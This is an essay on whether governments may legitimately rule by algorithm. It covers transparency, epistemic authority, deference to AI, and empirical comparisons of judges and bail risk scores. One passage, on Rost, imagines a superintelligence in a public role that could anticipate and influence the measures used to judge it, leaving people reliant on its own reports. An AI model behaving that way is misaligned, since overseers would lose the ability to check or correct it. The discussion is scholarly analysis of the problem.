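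Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI can be as transparent as people but argues that its opacity is worse. He says that human thinking, though hidden, is fairly stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. He argues that humans are racist in predictable ways, whereas an opaque system may produce new kinds of racism and new ways of hiding them. His other example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, is less relevant to routine government work such as tax administration. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situation.

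Hill's point about discrimination is plausible, but it mainly supports testing algorithms more thoroughly. An auditor might find an unfamiliar bias by comparing thousands of decisions across groups, but the bias probably wouldn't be visible in a letter to one taxpayer about why the system chose her.

Legitimacy depends more on whether other people can hold officials to the reasons they give than on whether those reasons accurately describe what led to their decisions. Suppose a judge refuses bail because the defendant has no ties to the community. A lawyer can bring the defendant's employer and mother to court to show that he does. If the judge then releases someone else with no such ties, an appeal court can ask her to explain the difference. If her stated reason does not justify the decision, the court can overturn it, whatever actually led her to refuse bail.

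The bail study shows that having to state reasons can be a weak constraint, since judges can mention community ties and then follow the prosecutor. An agency that uses an algorithm could be required to state a reason for every adverse decision and to withdraw any decision that the reason fails to support. It would then be answerable in roughly the way that a good court is. The double-standard objection works against people who want to see inside the machine simply because it is a machine, but it does not help an official whose only answer to the baker is that her score was high.

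### What governments owe the people they govern

Even philosophers who agree that governments must account for their algorithms disagree about what a good account contains.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns (2017) asks whose standards the justification for an algorithmic decision has to satisfy. A bank may defend a refused loan by citing the past success of its machine learning, while the applicant may distrust machine learning altogether. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can veto even the most careful system. Binns proposes the standard of public reason, under which the bank must justify its system by facts and values that all reasonable people could accept. This is close to Estlund's requirement that political power be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The standard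 also limits complaints, so a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion cannot object when a scoring system stops favouring him.

On Binns's account, opacity does not automatically make algorithmic rule illegitimate, because the goals a system serves can matter more than how it reached a particular output. But if a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced the result, he thinks we may decide that the justification fails by default.

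The philosopher Seth Lazar bases the duty to explain on publicity. As summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he holds that knowledge of governing power must be widely available, that people must be able to challenge that power if necessary, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes the resulting duty as giving the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine that she is governed legitimately. On this view, explanation is a kind of evidence that lets citizens check whether power meets other standards, such as proper authorisation and equal treatment.

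In *Beyond Transparency* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that these accounts pay too little attention to a system's effects on society. She contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who defends an individual right to explanation. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system, including its data, operators and results. Officials would have to defend their reasons for setting it up, what they told it to optimise, how well it does this, and who gains and loses. She compares a new algorithm to a new budget rule. Both redistribute benefits and burdens, so she thinks citizens should judge them on political as well as legal grounds.

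Pamuk's best example is the grading of A-levels, the school-leaving exams that the UK government cancelled during the Covid-19 pandemic. An algorithm predicted grades from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the system met the standards she attributes to Lazar, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. People could then see how those choices had hurt state schools, and two senior officials resigned after public protests.

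The grading algorithm did not use machine learning, as Pamuk notes, and the public turned against it after learning how it worked. So people can object to algorithmic power for reasons other than opacity. It is harder to say whether the system was illegitimate, since a legitimate procedure can produce an unfair policy. If anything, it counts in the procedure's favour that citizens could find out who was responsible and hold them to account.

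Her other main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child reported to a Pennsylvania county is being maltreated. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but this openness mostly helped researchers. Experts still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk complains that officials never defended its goals and trade-offs in a public forum where they could reach the families most affected.

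A justification of the whole system would still not tell the baker how to answer her own audit. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) comes closer to what she needs, arguing that algorithms should help people understand why a decision is correct and that this matters more than revealing how the algorithms work. A government that coerces the baker in the public's name probably owes her this understanding as well as a defence of the whole system.

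Pamuk criticises public reason for making citizens passive, because it measures decisions against a rational standard that is beyond political dispute. She would let officials appeal to partisan values and let the public judge the result. This may leave people who cannot vote unprotected, as one of her own cases shows. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups, and 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked in the first month and a half. If most voters liked the policy, political accountability alone would not protect the students. Pamuk would still let them go to court, but a standard like Binns's also explains why a majority's approval would not be enough.

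In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are dominated, and therefore unfree, when they live under someone else's uncontrolled power, as a slave does even with a kind master. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Jonne Maas (2025) finds three sources of domination in AI: developers and deployers make decisions that affect everyone else, black-box models leave gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it hard for those affected to resist. Opacity is responsible for only the second, so making a system more explainable would not be enough to remove the domination.

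On this view, the baker's complaint is that the agency can do this to her and nobody can stop it. An explanation is valuable to her if she can use it to force a change. The view also offers a way around Volkov's problem, because the party that dominates her is always a person or an organisation, so it doesn't matter that algorithms have no duties. It is less clear how much control is enough. No taxpayer can personally control a tax agency, and an agency that needed each taxpayer's permission would collect very little tax.

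The accounts disagree about an opaque model with good institutions around it. Suppose the tax agency publishes the model's aims and error rates, defends them before parliament, and lets anyone appeal to an independent officer who must decide without seeing the score. Pamuk and Maas would have much less to object to. Binns could accept the model if its aims and the evidence for its accuracy would satisfy all reasonable people. On the strong premise that Chomanski rejects, the model would still be illegitimate. This seems too harsh, since the baker can learn what the agency is trying to do and get a decision from someone who has to give her reasons. If the agency abolished the appeal and stopped publishing the error rates, the same model would be much harder to defend.

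### Do people accept algorithmic decisions?

These accounts concern whether a government has the right to rule by algorithm. Abiri instead uses "legitimacy" as many sociologists do, to mean people's belief that it has that right. He argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system made them, so good performance does not guarantee acceptance. He cites research suggesting that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when authorities explain them intelligibly.

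People's belief that a government is legitimate can differ from its actual right to rule. A popular government may persecute a minority with wide approval, and people may hate a tax that a fair procedure produced. A government could even win acceptance for an opaque system with plausible but false explanations. Writers on algorithms often blur such distinctions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions mostly invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it.

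*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Finnish adults to study how people perceive the legitimacy of software that screens passengers crossing EU borders. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to questions about air or sea travel. They asked what rate of false positives (innocent travellers flagged by the software) would be justifiable in a search for criminals and terrorists, and also asked about the use of personal data. The questions assumed no technical knowledge, so respondents could say how many mistakes they would tolerate without knowing how the software makes them.

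*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) asked people about algorithms that make recommendations on hiring or bail. Some participants first rated how fair such decisions already were in their own country, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and their support for it, then imagined it in use in their country and rated the fairness of hiring or bail decisions again. These ratings can show whether people judge an algorithm less severely when they already distrust the officials who would receive its recommendations, which is the sort of comparison Chomanski thinks we should make.

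Perceived fairness also depends on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 online experiment in the United States in which participants considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones for tasks such as hiring and evaluating workers. They thought that algorithms lacked intuition and found it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate people. Explaining the model would not obviously remove that objection. The review also reports that the data on perceived fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies, and that a survey of 83 empirical papers found that researchers study trust inconsistently.

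How much such findings matter to actual legitimacy depends on the theory. Binns asks what reasonable people could accept, so a survey of what people do accept is at most weak evidence. Pamuk gives actual public opinion a larger role, because she wants citizens to judge officials' justifications and punish bad ones. Even on her view, a survey is a poor substitute for that process, because respondents usually have not heard an official defend the system and cannot remove anyone if the defence is bad.

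## When is an algorithm an epistemic authority?

To judge whether an official ought to rely on an algorithm, philosophers of knowledge use a test borrowed from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who devised it for authorities that give orders. Surveys cannot settle the question, because the public can distrust a good algorithm or accept a bad one.

### Raz's test

Raz thought of authority as a service to the people under it. As Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, this "service conception" holds that an authority is legitimate when people comply better with reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons themselves. A swimmer, for example, has good reason to stay out of dangerous currents. If she avoids them more reliably by obeying the lifeguard's flags than by studying the water, the flags have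 authority over her, even if she doesn't know how the lifeguard judges the currents. The flags have less authority over a local diver who knows the currents better than the lifeguard does.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the test from action to belief. Someone is an authority for you on a subject if you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

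Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, adds that such authority holds only for a particular person, subject and time, and relative to a goal such as knowledge or understanding. A virologist may be an authority on viruses for a plumber, but probably not for another virologist. The authority must also be substantially better placed than the other person, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can lapse, as when a doctor whose advice was always sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Similarly, a tax model might be an authority for inspectors on restaurants but not on shipping firms, and it could stop being one when evaders change their methods.

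### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Raz and Zagzebski both hold that an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons on the matter, which they call preemption. If a red flag is up but the water looks calm, a swimmer should not weigh the calm water against the flag, because the lifeguard presumably considered how the water looked before raising the flag.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the same view to AI and gives the main argument for it, which is based on track records. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often if you adopt its verdicts outright. If you weigh them against your own opinion, you will sometimes reject a verdict, and most of the verdicts you reject will probably have been correct.

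On the rival total-evidence view, an authority's judgment is weighty evidence that people should add to whatever else they know. Lange prefers this view, partly because he thinks AI strengthens the standard objections to preemption. An authority may have missed something that a layperson knows, and people impressed by a system's record may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which can warn others of a mistake, but a system may give no such sign. An official who discards her own reasons in favor of an unexplained output is left with that output as her only reason.

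Lange's own rule is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In most cases this rule and preemption lead to the same decision. Defenders of preemption also allow people to question whether a source is still an authority. One of them, Thomas Grundmann, says laypeople can reject a claim if other authorities disagree, if it rests on a logical mistake, or if it implies something false in another field. So the two differ in practice mainly in Lange's last situation, where the official knows something that the algorithm may not have used.

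### What deference gains and loses

Suppose an inspector and an algorithm each judge whether certain businesses have evaded tax. The algorithm is right 85% of the time and the inspector 70%. Their errors are independent, which means that the inspector is no more likely to be wrong about a case because the algorithm is. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of cases with each outcome:

| | Inspector right | Inspector wrong | Total |
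|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 59.5% | 25.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm wrong | 10.5% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 25.5% + 10.5% = 36% of cases. The algorithm is right in about 71% of those (25.5/36).

If the inspector always adopts the algorithm's verdict, she is right 85% of the time. If she overrides it at random in half of their disagreements, she is right in the 59.5% of cases where both were right and in half of the 36% where they disagreed, for a total of 77.5%. Random overrides lower her accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, which illustrates the track-record argument.

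But the inspector may have some ability to tell which cases the algorithm gets wrong. Among the cases where they disagree, let *h* be the share of the algorithm's mistakes that she overrides, and *f* the share of its correct verdicts that she overrides. Her accuracy is then

$$A = 0.85 + 0.105h - 0.255f$$

If she could spot every mistake without overriding a correct verdict, she would reach 95.5% accuracy and would be wrong only where both she and the algorithm were wrong from the start. If she overrides 60% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct verdicts, she reaches about 88.8%, which is better than either of them alone. If she overrides 60% of the mistakes but also 40% of the correct verdicts, she falls to 81.1%, which is worse than the algorithm alone. Her suspicions are better than chance in this last case, but most of her overrides are still wrong because the algorithm is right in most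 disagreements. Overriding it improves her results only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

Whether she can manage that depends on what she knows. Suppose the algorithm flags the bakery with the large cash deposits, and the inspector knows about its coffee sales, which are missing from the algorithm's data. Preemption made sense for the swimmer because the lifeguard had seen the same water, but here the inspector has information that the algorithm lacks. An impression that the baker has an honest face would be a much worse reason to override the flag, since nothing suggests that the algorithm makes more mistakes about people with honest faces.

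The two views of deference can differ even if the inspector cannot spot the algorithm's mistakes. Assume that half the businesses are evaders, and that she and the algorithm are each as accurate about evaders as about honest firms. If she weighs both verdicts as evidence, she will still side with the algorithm in every disagreement because it is more reliable, so she will reach the same verdicts as someone who accepts preemption. However, she should be about 93% confident when the algorithm agrees with her and 71% confident when it does not. Someone who has set her own opinion aside would be 85% confident every time. If the agency wants to be 80% sure before it raids a business, the first inspector would raid only the businesses that both she and the algorithm flagged, while the second would raid every business that the algorithm flagged. A less reliable person's judgment can therefore still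 be useful, provided she forms it before she sees the algorithm's.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the inspector were wrong in every case the algorithm got wrong, and in some others, they would disagree in only 15% of cases, and the algorithm would be right in all of them, so no override could help. If they were never wrong about the same case, one of them would always be right, and a perfect judge of their disagreements would never be wrong. An agency that wants to benefit from its inspectors' judgment should therefore look for people who make different mistakes from the algorithm, even if they are no more accurate overall.

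### Can a system without beliefs be an authority?

The calculation requires only the rates at which the algorithm and the inspector are right. Some philosophers think being right at a high rate is not enough to make something an authority. According to Lange, belief-based accounts also require it to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Functionalist accounts, such as the philosopher Rico Hauswald's, count an algorithm as an authority if it is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge.

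Hauswald has applied this approach to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) reports that he considered arguments for and against counting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as epistemic authorities, and favoured revising the standard view to include them. But he also thinks preemption is never justified, according to *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025). So a person can accept that a machine is an authority without thinking its output should replace human reasons.

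Lange agrees with Hauswald that some systems may qualify. He finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and so rejects accounts that require an authority to have beliefs. This argument will persuade only people who share his intuition, and the way people treat simpler devices counts against it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people do not usually treat calculators or clocks as epistemic authorities as they do clinicians, because such devices have no expertise, judgment or responsibility. A calculator is far better than its user at long division, so if reliability were enough, it would be an authority on long division, a conclusion that a functionalist could accept.

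*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities, and argues that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarise the argument, understanding involves recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth matters, and being able to act on it. *New Publication*, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's announcement of the paper, says that on this view AI can hold at most "weak authority", and only in certain contexts.

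Ferrario and his co-authors think that full expertise and authority can belong to a hybrid agent, which is a person together with a system that the person has successfully made their own. The inspector who reached 88.8% is a plausible example, since she understood tax well enough to correct the algorithm and improve on its results. But the inspector who fell to 81.1% also understood tax, and she made the algorithm's results worse. Adding a person who understands the subject does not guarantee a better source, so officials still have to compare the pair's record with the algorithm's.

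The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors may rely on accurate predictions that nobody can explain, just as they may prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although nobody knows exactly why it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medical researchers don't simply accept such gaps. They run trials and look for causes, because doctors and patients want to know why something is so as well as whether it is. Since machine learning finds correlations, Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that AI cannot be an authority in medicine as long as researchers there are looking for causes.

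Their conclusion is too broad if, as Jäger thinks, authority is relative to a goal. A system could be an authority on whether a patient has skin cancer without being one on what caused it. Similarly, a tax agency's algorithm could be an authority for choosing audits but not for imposing penalties. A reliable correlation may be enough to decide whose accounts to open first, but to penalise the baker, the agency has to establish what she did, and her resemblance to past evaders does not establish that.

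Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that philosophers who compare AI to human experts are trying to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. This seems right if a source is an authority because it is more likely to be correct. A sailor does better by consulting a tide table than by guessing, even though the table has no beliefs. Lack of understanding is still a reason for caution, because a source that understands its subject may notice when a case is unusual. An inspector who learns that a flood closed a bakery for a month will expect strange accounts, while a model with no data on floods may give the bakery an ordinary-looking score.

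Mizrahi objects instead that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a similar assumption in the philosophy of science. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and philosophers largely accept that this requires trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Accountability also matters for reliability, since people who expect to answer for their mistakes have a reason to avoid them. But a source such as a tide table can be reliable without being accountable. An algorithm's lack of accountability is a stronger objection to letting it decide than to believing its output.

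### Being right and being in charge

People who argue for using an algorithm in government may conflate three claims, each of which can be true when another is false: that the algorithm is superior to the official, that the official is justified in believing this, and that the algorithm should therefore decide.

An untested algorithm might be better than every inspector in the agency. An inspector who deferred to it would get good results, but only by luck, because she would have no grounds for choosing it over a worse one. Conversely, a careful trial might happen to contain unusually easy cases, and inspectors who relied on it would be justified but mistaken in thinking the algorithm superior. Jäger calls a source a "recognised authority" for a person if it is substantially better placed than she is and she correctly believes this. But her belief could be correct by luck, so the inspector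 also needs evidence.

An inspector may have to rely on other people for evidence of an algorithm's quality. On Jäger's definition, the algorithm is not a recognised authority for her if she has no belief about its quality, even if she recognises a statistician as an authority and the statistician recognises the algorithm as one. The statistician can tell her about the algorithm, but she will need to know which kinds of business the tests covered and whose judgments it outperformed. If it outperformed trainees, an experienced inspector still has little evidence that it is better than she is.

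*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. Even if the agency had excellent grounds for adopting the algorithm, an inspector who accepts every verdict outright will stop producing independent judgments that could show the algorithm is getting worse. She could avoid this by deferring in her decisions while still recording what she would have decided alone.

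Even a justified belief that an algorithm is superior does not give it a right to decide. *Epistemology and Politics of AI* asks whether a decision-maker's justification for relying on machine learning also justifies deploying it politically, and argues that this raises a series of problems. An official's evidence may satisfy her without giving the people she coerces a reason they could accept. Estlund's expert/boss objection, which he made about people, applies at least as strongly to software. A baker would have no duty to pay a stranger who knew the tax code perfectly and demanded money from her, even if the sum were exactly what she owed the state.

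Raz's test derives authority from the fact that people do better by following a source, but it preserves this distinction because the result depends on whose reasons are in question. An inspector has a reason to find evaders, so if the algorithm helps her find more of them, it can pass the test for her. When the algorithm selects an honest baker for an audit, it does not help her comply with her own duty to pay tax. She may have a more general reason to support a tax system that catches evaders, but whether this obliges her to accept selection by software depends on what citizens owe that system, which the algorithm's accuracy cannot settle. A system can therefore have authority for an official without having authority over the citizens she deals with.

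Accuracy also doesn't measure how much each kind of mistake matters. The 85% figure gives equal weight to a missed evader and a needless audit. An agency that considers bothering honest people much worse might prefer an inspector who makes more mistakes overall but orders fewer needless audits. Somebody has to decide how many needless audits are acceptable for each evader caught, and being better at detecting evasion does not qualify anyone to decide this for everybody else.

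Courts can draw the same line between advising and deciding. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. As Rost reads the ruling, the tool could inform a sentence but not determine it. In theory this respects Estlund's point, because the judge remains the boss and the algorithm is at most an expert, but it works only if the judge can still form her own judgment.

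An algorithm's superiority can still matter politically. A legislature might authorise an agency to follow an algorithm because it makes fewer mistakes, and this could be an excellent reason. The officials' right to act on the output would then come from the legislature's decision, and the algorithm's accuracy would help to show that the decision was wise.

### When the gap in ability is very large

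These distinctions might seem pointless when the algorithm is far more accurate than the inspector. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time and the inspector still 70%, with independent errors, they would disagree in 30.4% of cases, and the algorithm would be right in about 98% of those. Even if she caught every mistake she could correct, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. With ordinary discernment, she would almost certainly lower accuracy by overriding the algorithm.

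This weakens one argument for human control. Lange thinks his account supports human oversight on purely epistemic grounds, because somebody has to notice when a system is wrong or outside its domain. This argument becomes weaker as the system makes fewer mistakes that a person could catch. People would still have to watch for a sudden failure, but anyone who wanted them to decide ordinary cases would need a moral or political reason.

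A wide gap in ability can also be harder to recognize. Rost thinks theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal abilities. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. Rost imagines giving a limited public role to a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human abilities across many domains. It might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. People would then have to rely on the system to tell them whether it was doing well.

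Rost reads Raz's test as applying only where people can independently evaluate the authority's performance. If so, a growing gap between the system's abilities and people's can defeat the case for deference, because people become less able to tell whether the system is superior even as its superiority becomes more likely. Jäger makes the milder point that laypeople may have trouble learning from a human expert whose knowledge is too far beyond theirs.

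The size of the gap probably matters less than whether the weaker party can still recognise success. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human, yet a beginner can see which side gave checkmate. A narrow tax model could far outperform inspectors without raising Rost's problem if audits reliably revealed who had evaded tax. The problem would arise if the system were also the only judge of what counted as evasion, or if it managed so much of the economy that nobody could separate its effects from those of other causes.

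Even a very large gap in accuracy between an algorithm and officials does not answer Estlund's objection, because he already grants that the experts may be right. If officials wrongly punish thirty people in every hundred and an algorithm would wrongly punish one, a legislature has a powerful reason to adopt the algorithm and might be doing something seriously wrong if it refused. Anyone who thinks outcomes matter to legitimacy should find the officials' procedure hard to defend. But the company that owned the algorithm would still not be entitled to start punishing people itself.

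## Do algorithms decide better than officials?

The case for deferring to an algorithm assumes that it is right more often than the official. The tax example used made-up accuracy rates, 70% for the inspector and 85% for the algorithm. Researchers have been looking for real rates since the 1950s, mostly in clinics and criminal courts.

### Clinicians and formulas

The first comparisons long predate machine learning. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians could predict people's behaviour better than a formula using the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining data about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another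 fixed procedure produces the answer. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of predictions and found that the mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the clinical one.

A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Someone who always chose the formula would therefore have done well overall, but in more than half of the studies would not have done substantially better than the clinicians.

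These studies compared ways of combining information, but an official's job also includes collecting it, and people may be much better at collecting than at combining. Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data a formula can use, so a mechanical prediction may depend on what a person noticed. A tax inspector could record that a bakery sells coffee, then use a formula to weight that fact.

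The old results also give little support for using opaque models. An equation with a few weighted terms can beat an expert and still be simple enough for anybody to check by hand. A public body that cites these results to justify a model nobody can explain needs evidence that the model also beats the simple equation.

### What the judge sees and the score does not

Research on criminal courts asks a similar question with higher stakes. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions, and many courts give the judge a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such scores, describe the two kinds of prediction as

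$$\hat{Y}_M=f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H=g(X,U,\varepsilon)$$

The machine's prediction depends only on recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction can also depend on relevant facts missing from the data, *U*, and on irrelevant impressions, *ε*. In the bakery case, the coffee sales belong to *U* and the baker's honest face to *ε*. The functions *f* and *g* represent how the machine and the judge, respectively, turn this information into a prediction.

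A judge can therefore know more than the algorithm and still predict worse, if the irrelevant impressions hurt the prediction more than the extra facts help it. There is a fair amount of evidence that judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies in which judges differed enormously in how they decided randomly assigned asylum cases. Judges also tend to simplify. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants.

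Neither finding shows that judges are usually wrong. A rule with two well-chosen factors can be surprisingly accurate, and judges who agree about a defendant's risk may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. To compare judges with an algorithm, researchers need to know what the defendants did next.

### Bail decisions in simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues reported the best-known result in favour of algorithms. They trained a model on past bail cases and asked what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. The model consisted of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

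The researchers chose bail because the law in the cases they studied required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would flee or be arrested again. This made it fairer to evaluate judges by their predictions than it would be at sentencing, where a judge might knowingly jail a low-risk offender because the crime deserved it.

The researchers still faced the problem of selective labels, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They got around it by using the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 900 behaved after release, so they can remove the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest,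 as if they had been jailed. That leaves 800 released defendants, whose behaviour the researchers can compare with that of the 800 the strict judge released.

In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, though a court could not achieve both reductions in full. The researchers also found that the algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" in these results mainly meant failing to appear in court.

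The judges did worst with high-risk defendants. According to the same review, they released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the current charge was serious. The stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than mainly the riskiest of the remaining defendants.

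A second model in the study predicted judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior, and it also reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model captures how judges usually respond to the recorded facts and omits whatever made them depart from that response in a particular case. Its better results suggest that these departures did more harm than good on average, even though some must have reflected facts missing from the file.

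The study simulated the algorithm's release decisions rather than testing them in court. The comparison with judges works well for the kinds of defendants whom some judges released and others jailed. For those whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how the defendants would have behaved if released. The judges were also most likely to know something about these defendants that the data left out.

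Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. An algorithm that took over only the decisions where such mistakes occurred would have improved the results. Whether it would have improved them by taking over every decision depended on one's policy preferences. The evidence is therefore stronger for replacing some of these judges' decisions than for replacing all of them.

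### Lay people against a commercial score

Kleinberg and colleagues built their own algorithm, but the tools courts buy may be much weaker. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, with people recruited online who had no legal training. The participants read short descriptions of defendants, predicted who would reoffend, and did about as well as COMPAS. *Psychological AI* cites this as evidence that COMPAS, which courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, cannot predict better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

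This result reflected poorly on COMPAS, but it was not good evidence that people predict well in court. Participants learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could adjust their later predictions. A judge may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved and never learns what a jailed one would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the immediate feedback probably explains the participants' relatively good performance. People were considerably less accurate in a follow-up by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) that did not give immediate feedback.

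Researchers in this field often pay participants according to the Brier score, which rewards people for stating their confidence realistically. The score for one prediction is $(p-y)^2$, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a defendant an 80% chance of reoffending scores 0.04 if the defendant reoffends and 0.64 if not. Judges have no comparable incentive, and may worry more about releasing one defendant who goes on to commit a notorious crime than about their average accuracy.

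The experiments also removed most of what makes a judge's task different from an algorithm's. Participants saw a tidy summary with the same kinds of relevant facts for every case, whereas a judge reads police reports and victims' statements and sees the defendant in person. The experiments don't show whether this extra information makes real judges better than the online workers, because some of it is informative, or worse, because there is more to distract them.

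COMPAS may also have been a weak algorithm to use as a comparison. *Psychological AI* describes it as using more than 130 undisclosed variables in an unknown way, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it which suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum. If those reconstructions are right, the secret method is not much more sophisticated than the formulas of the 1950s.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

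*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the most direct test so far, a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without depositing money.

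In a random half of hearings the judge received the recommendation, and in the other half the judge decided without it. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could see how often it matched the judge's decision even when the judge had not seen it:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
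|---|---|---|
| Both favour a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge gives a signature bond, score favours cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge requires cash bail, score favours a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score raised agreement from about 70% to 75.5%. The judge required cash bail about a quarter of the time with or without the score. More importantly, seeing the score did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong, either by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it or by releasing someone who then committed a crime.

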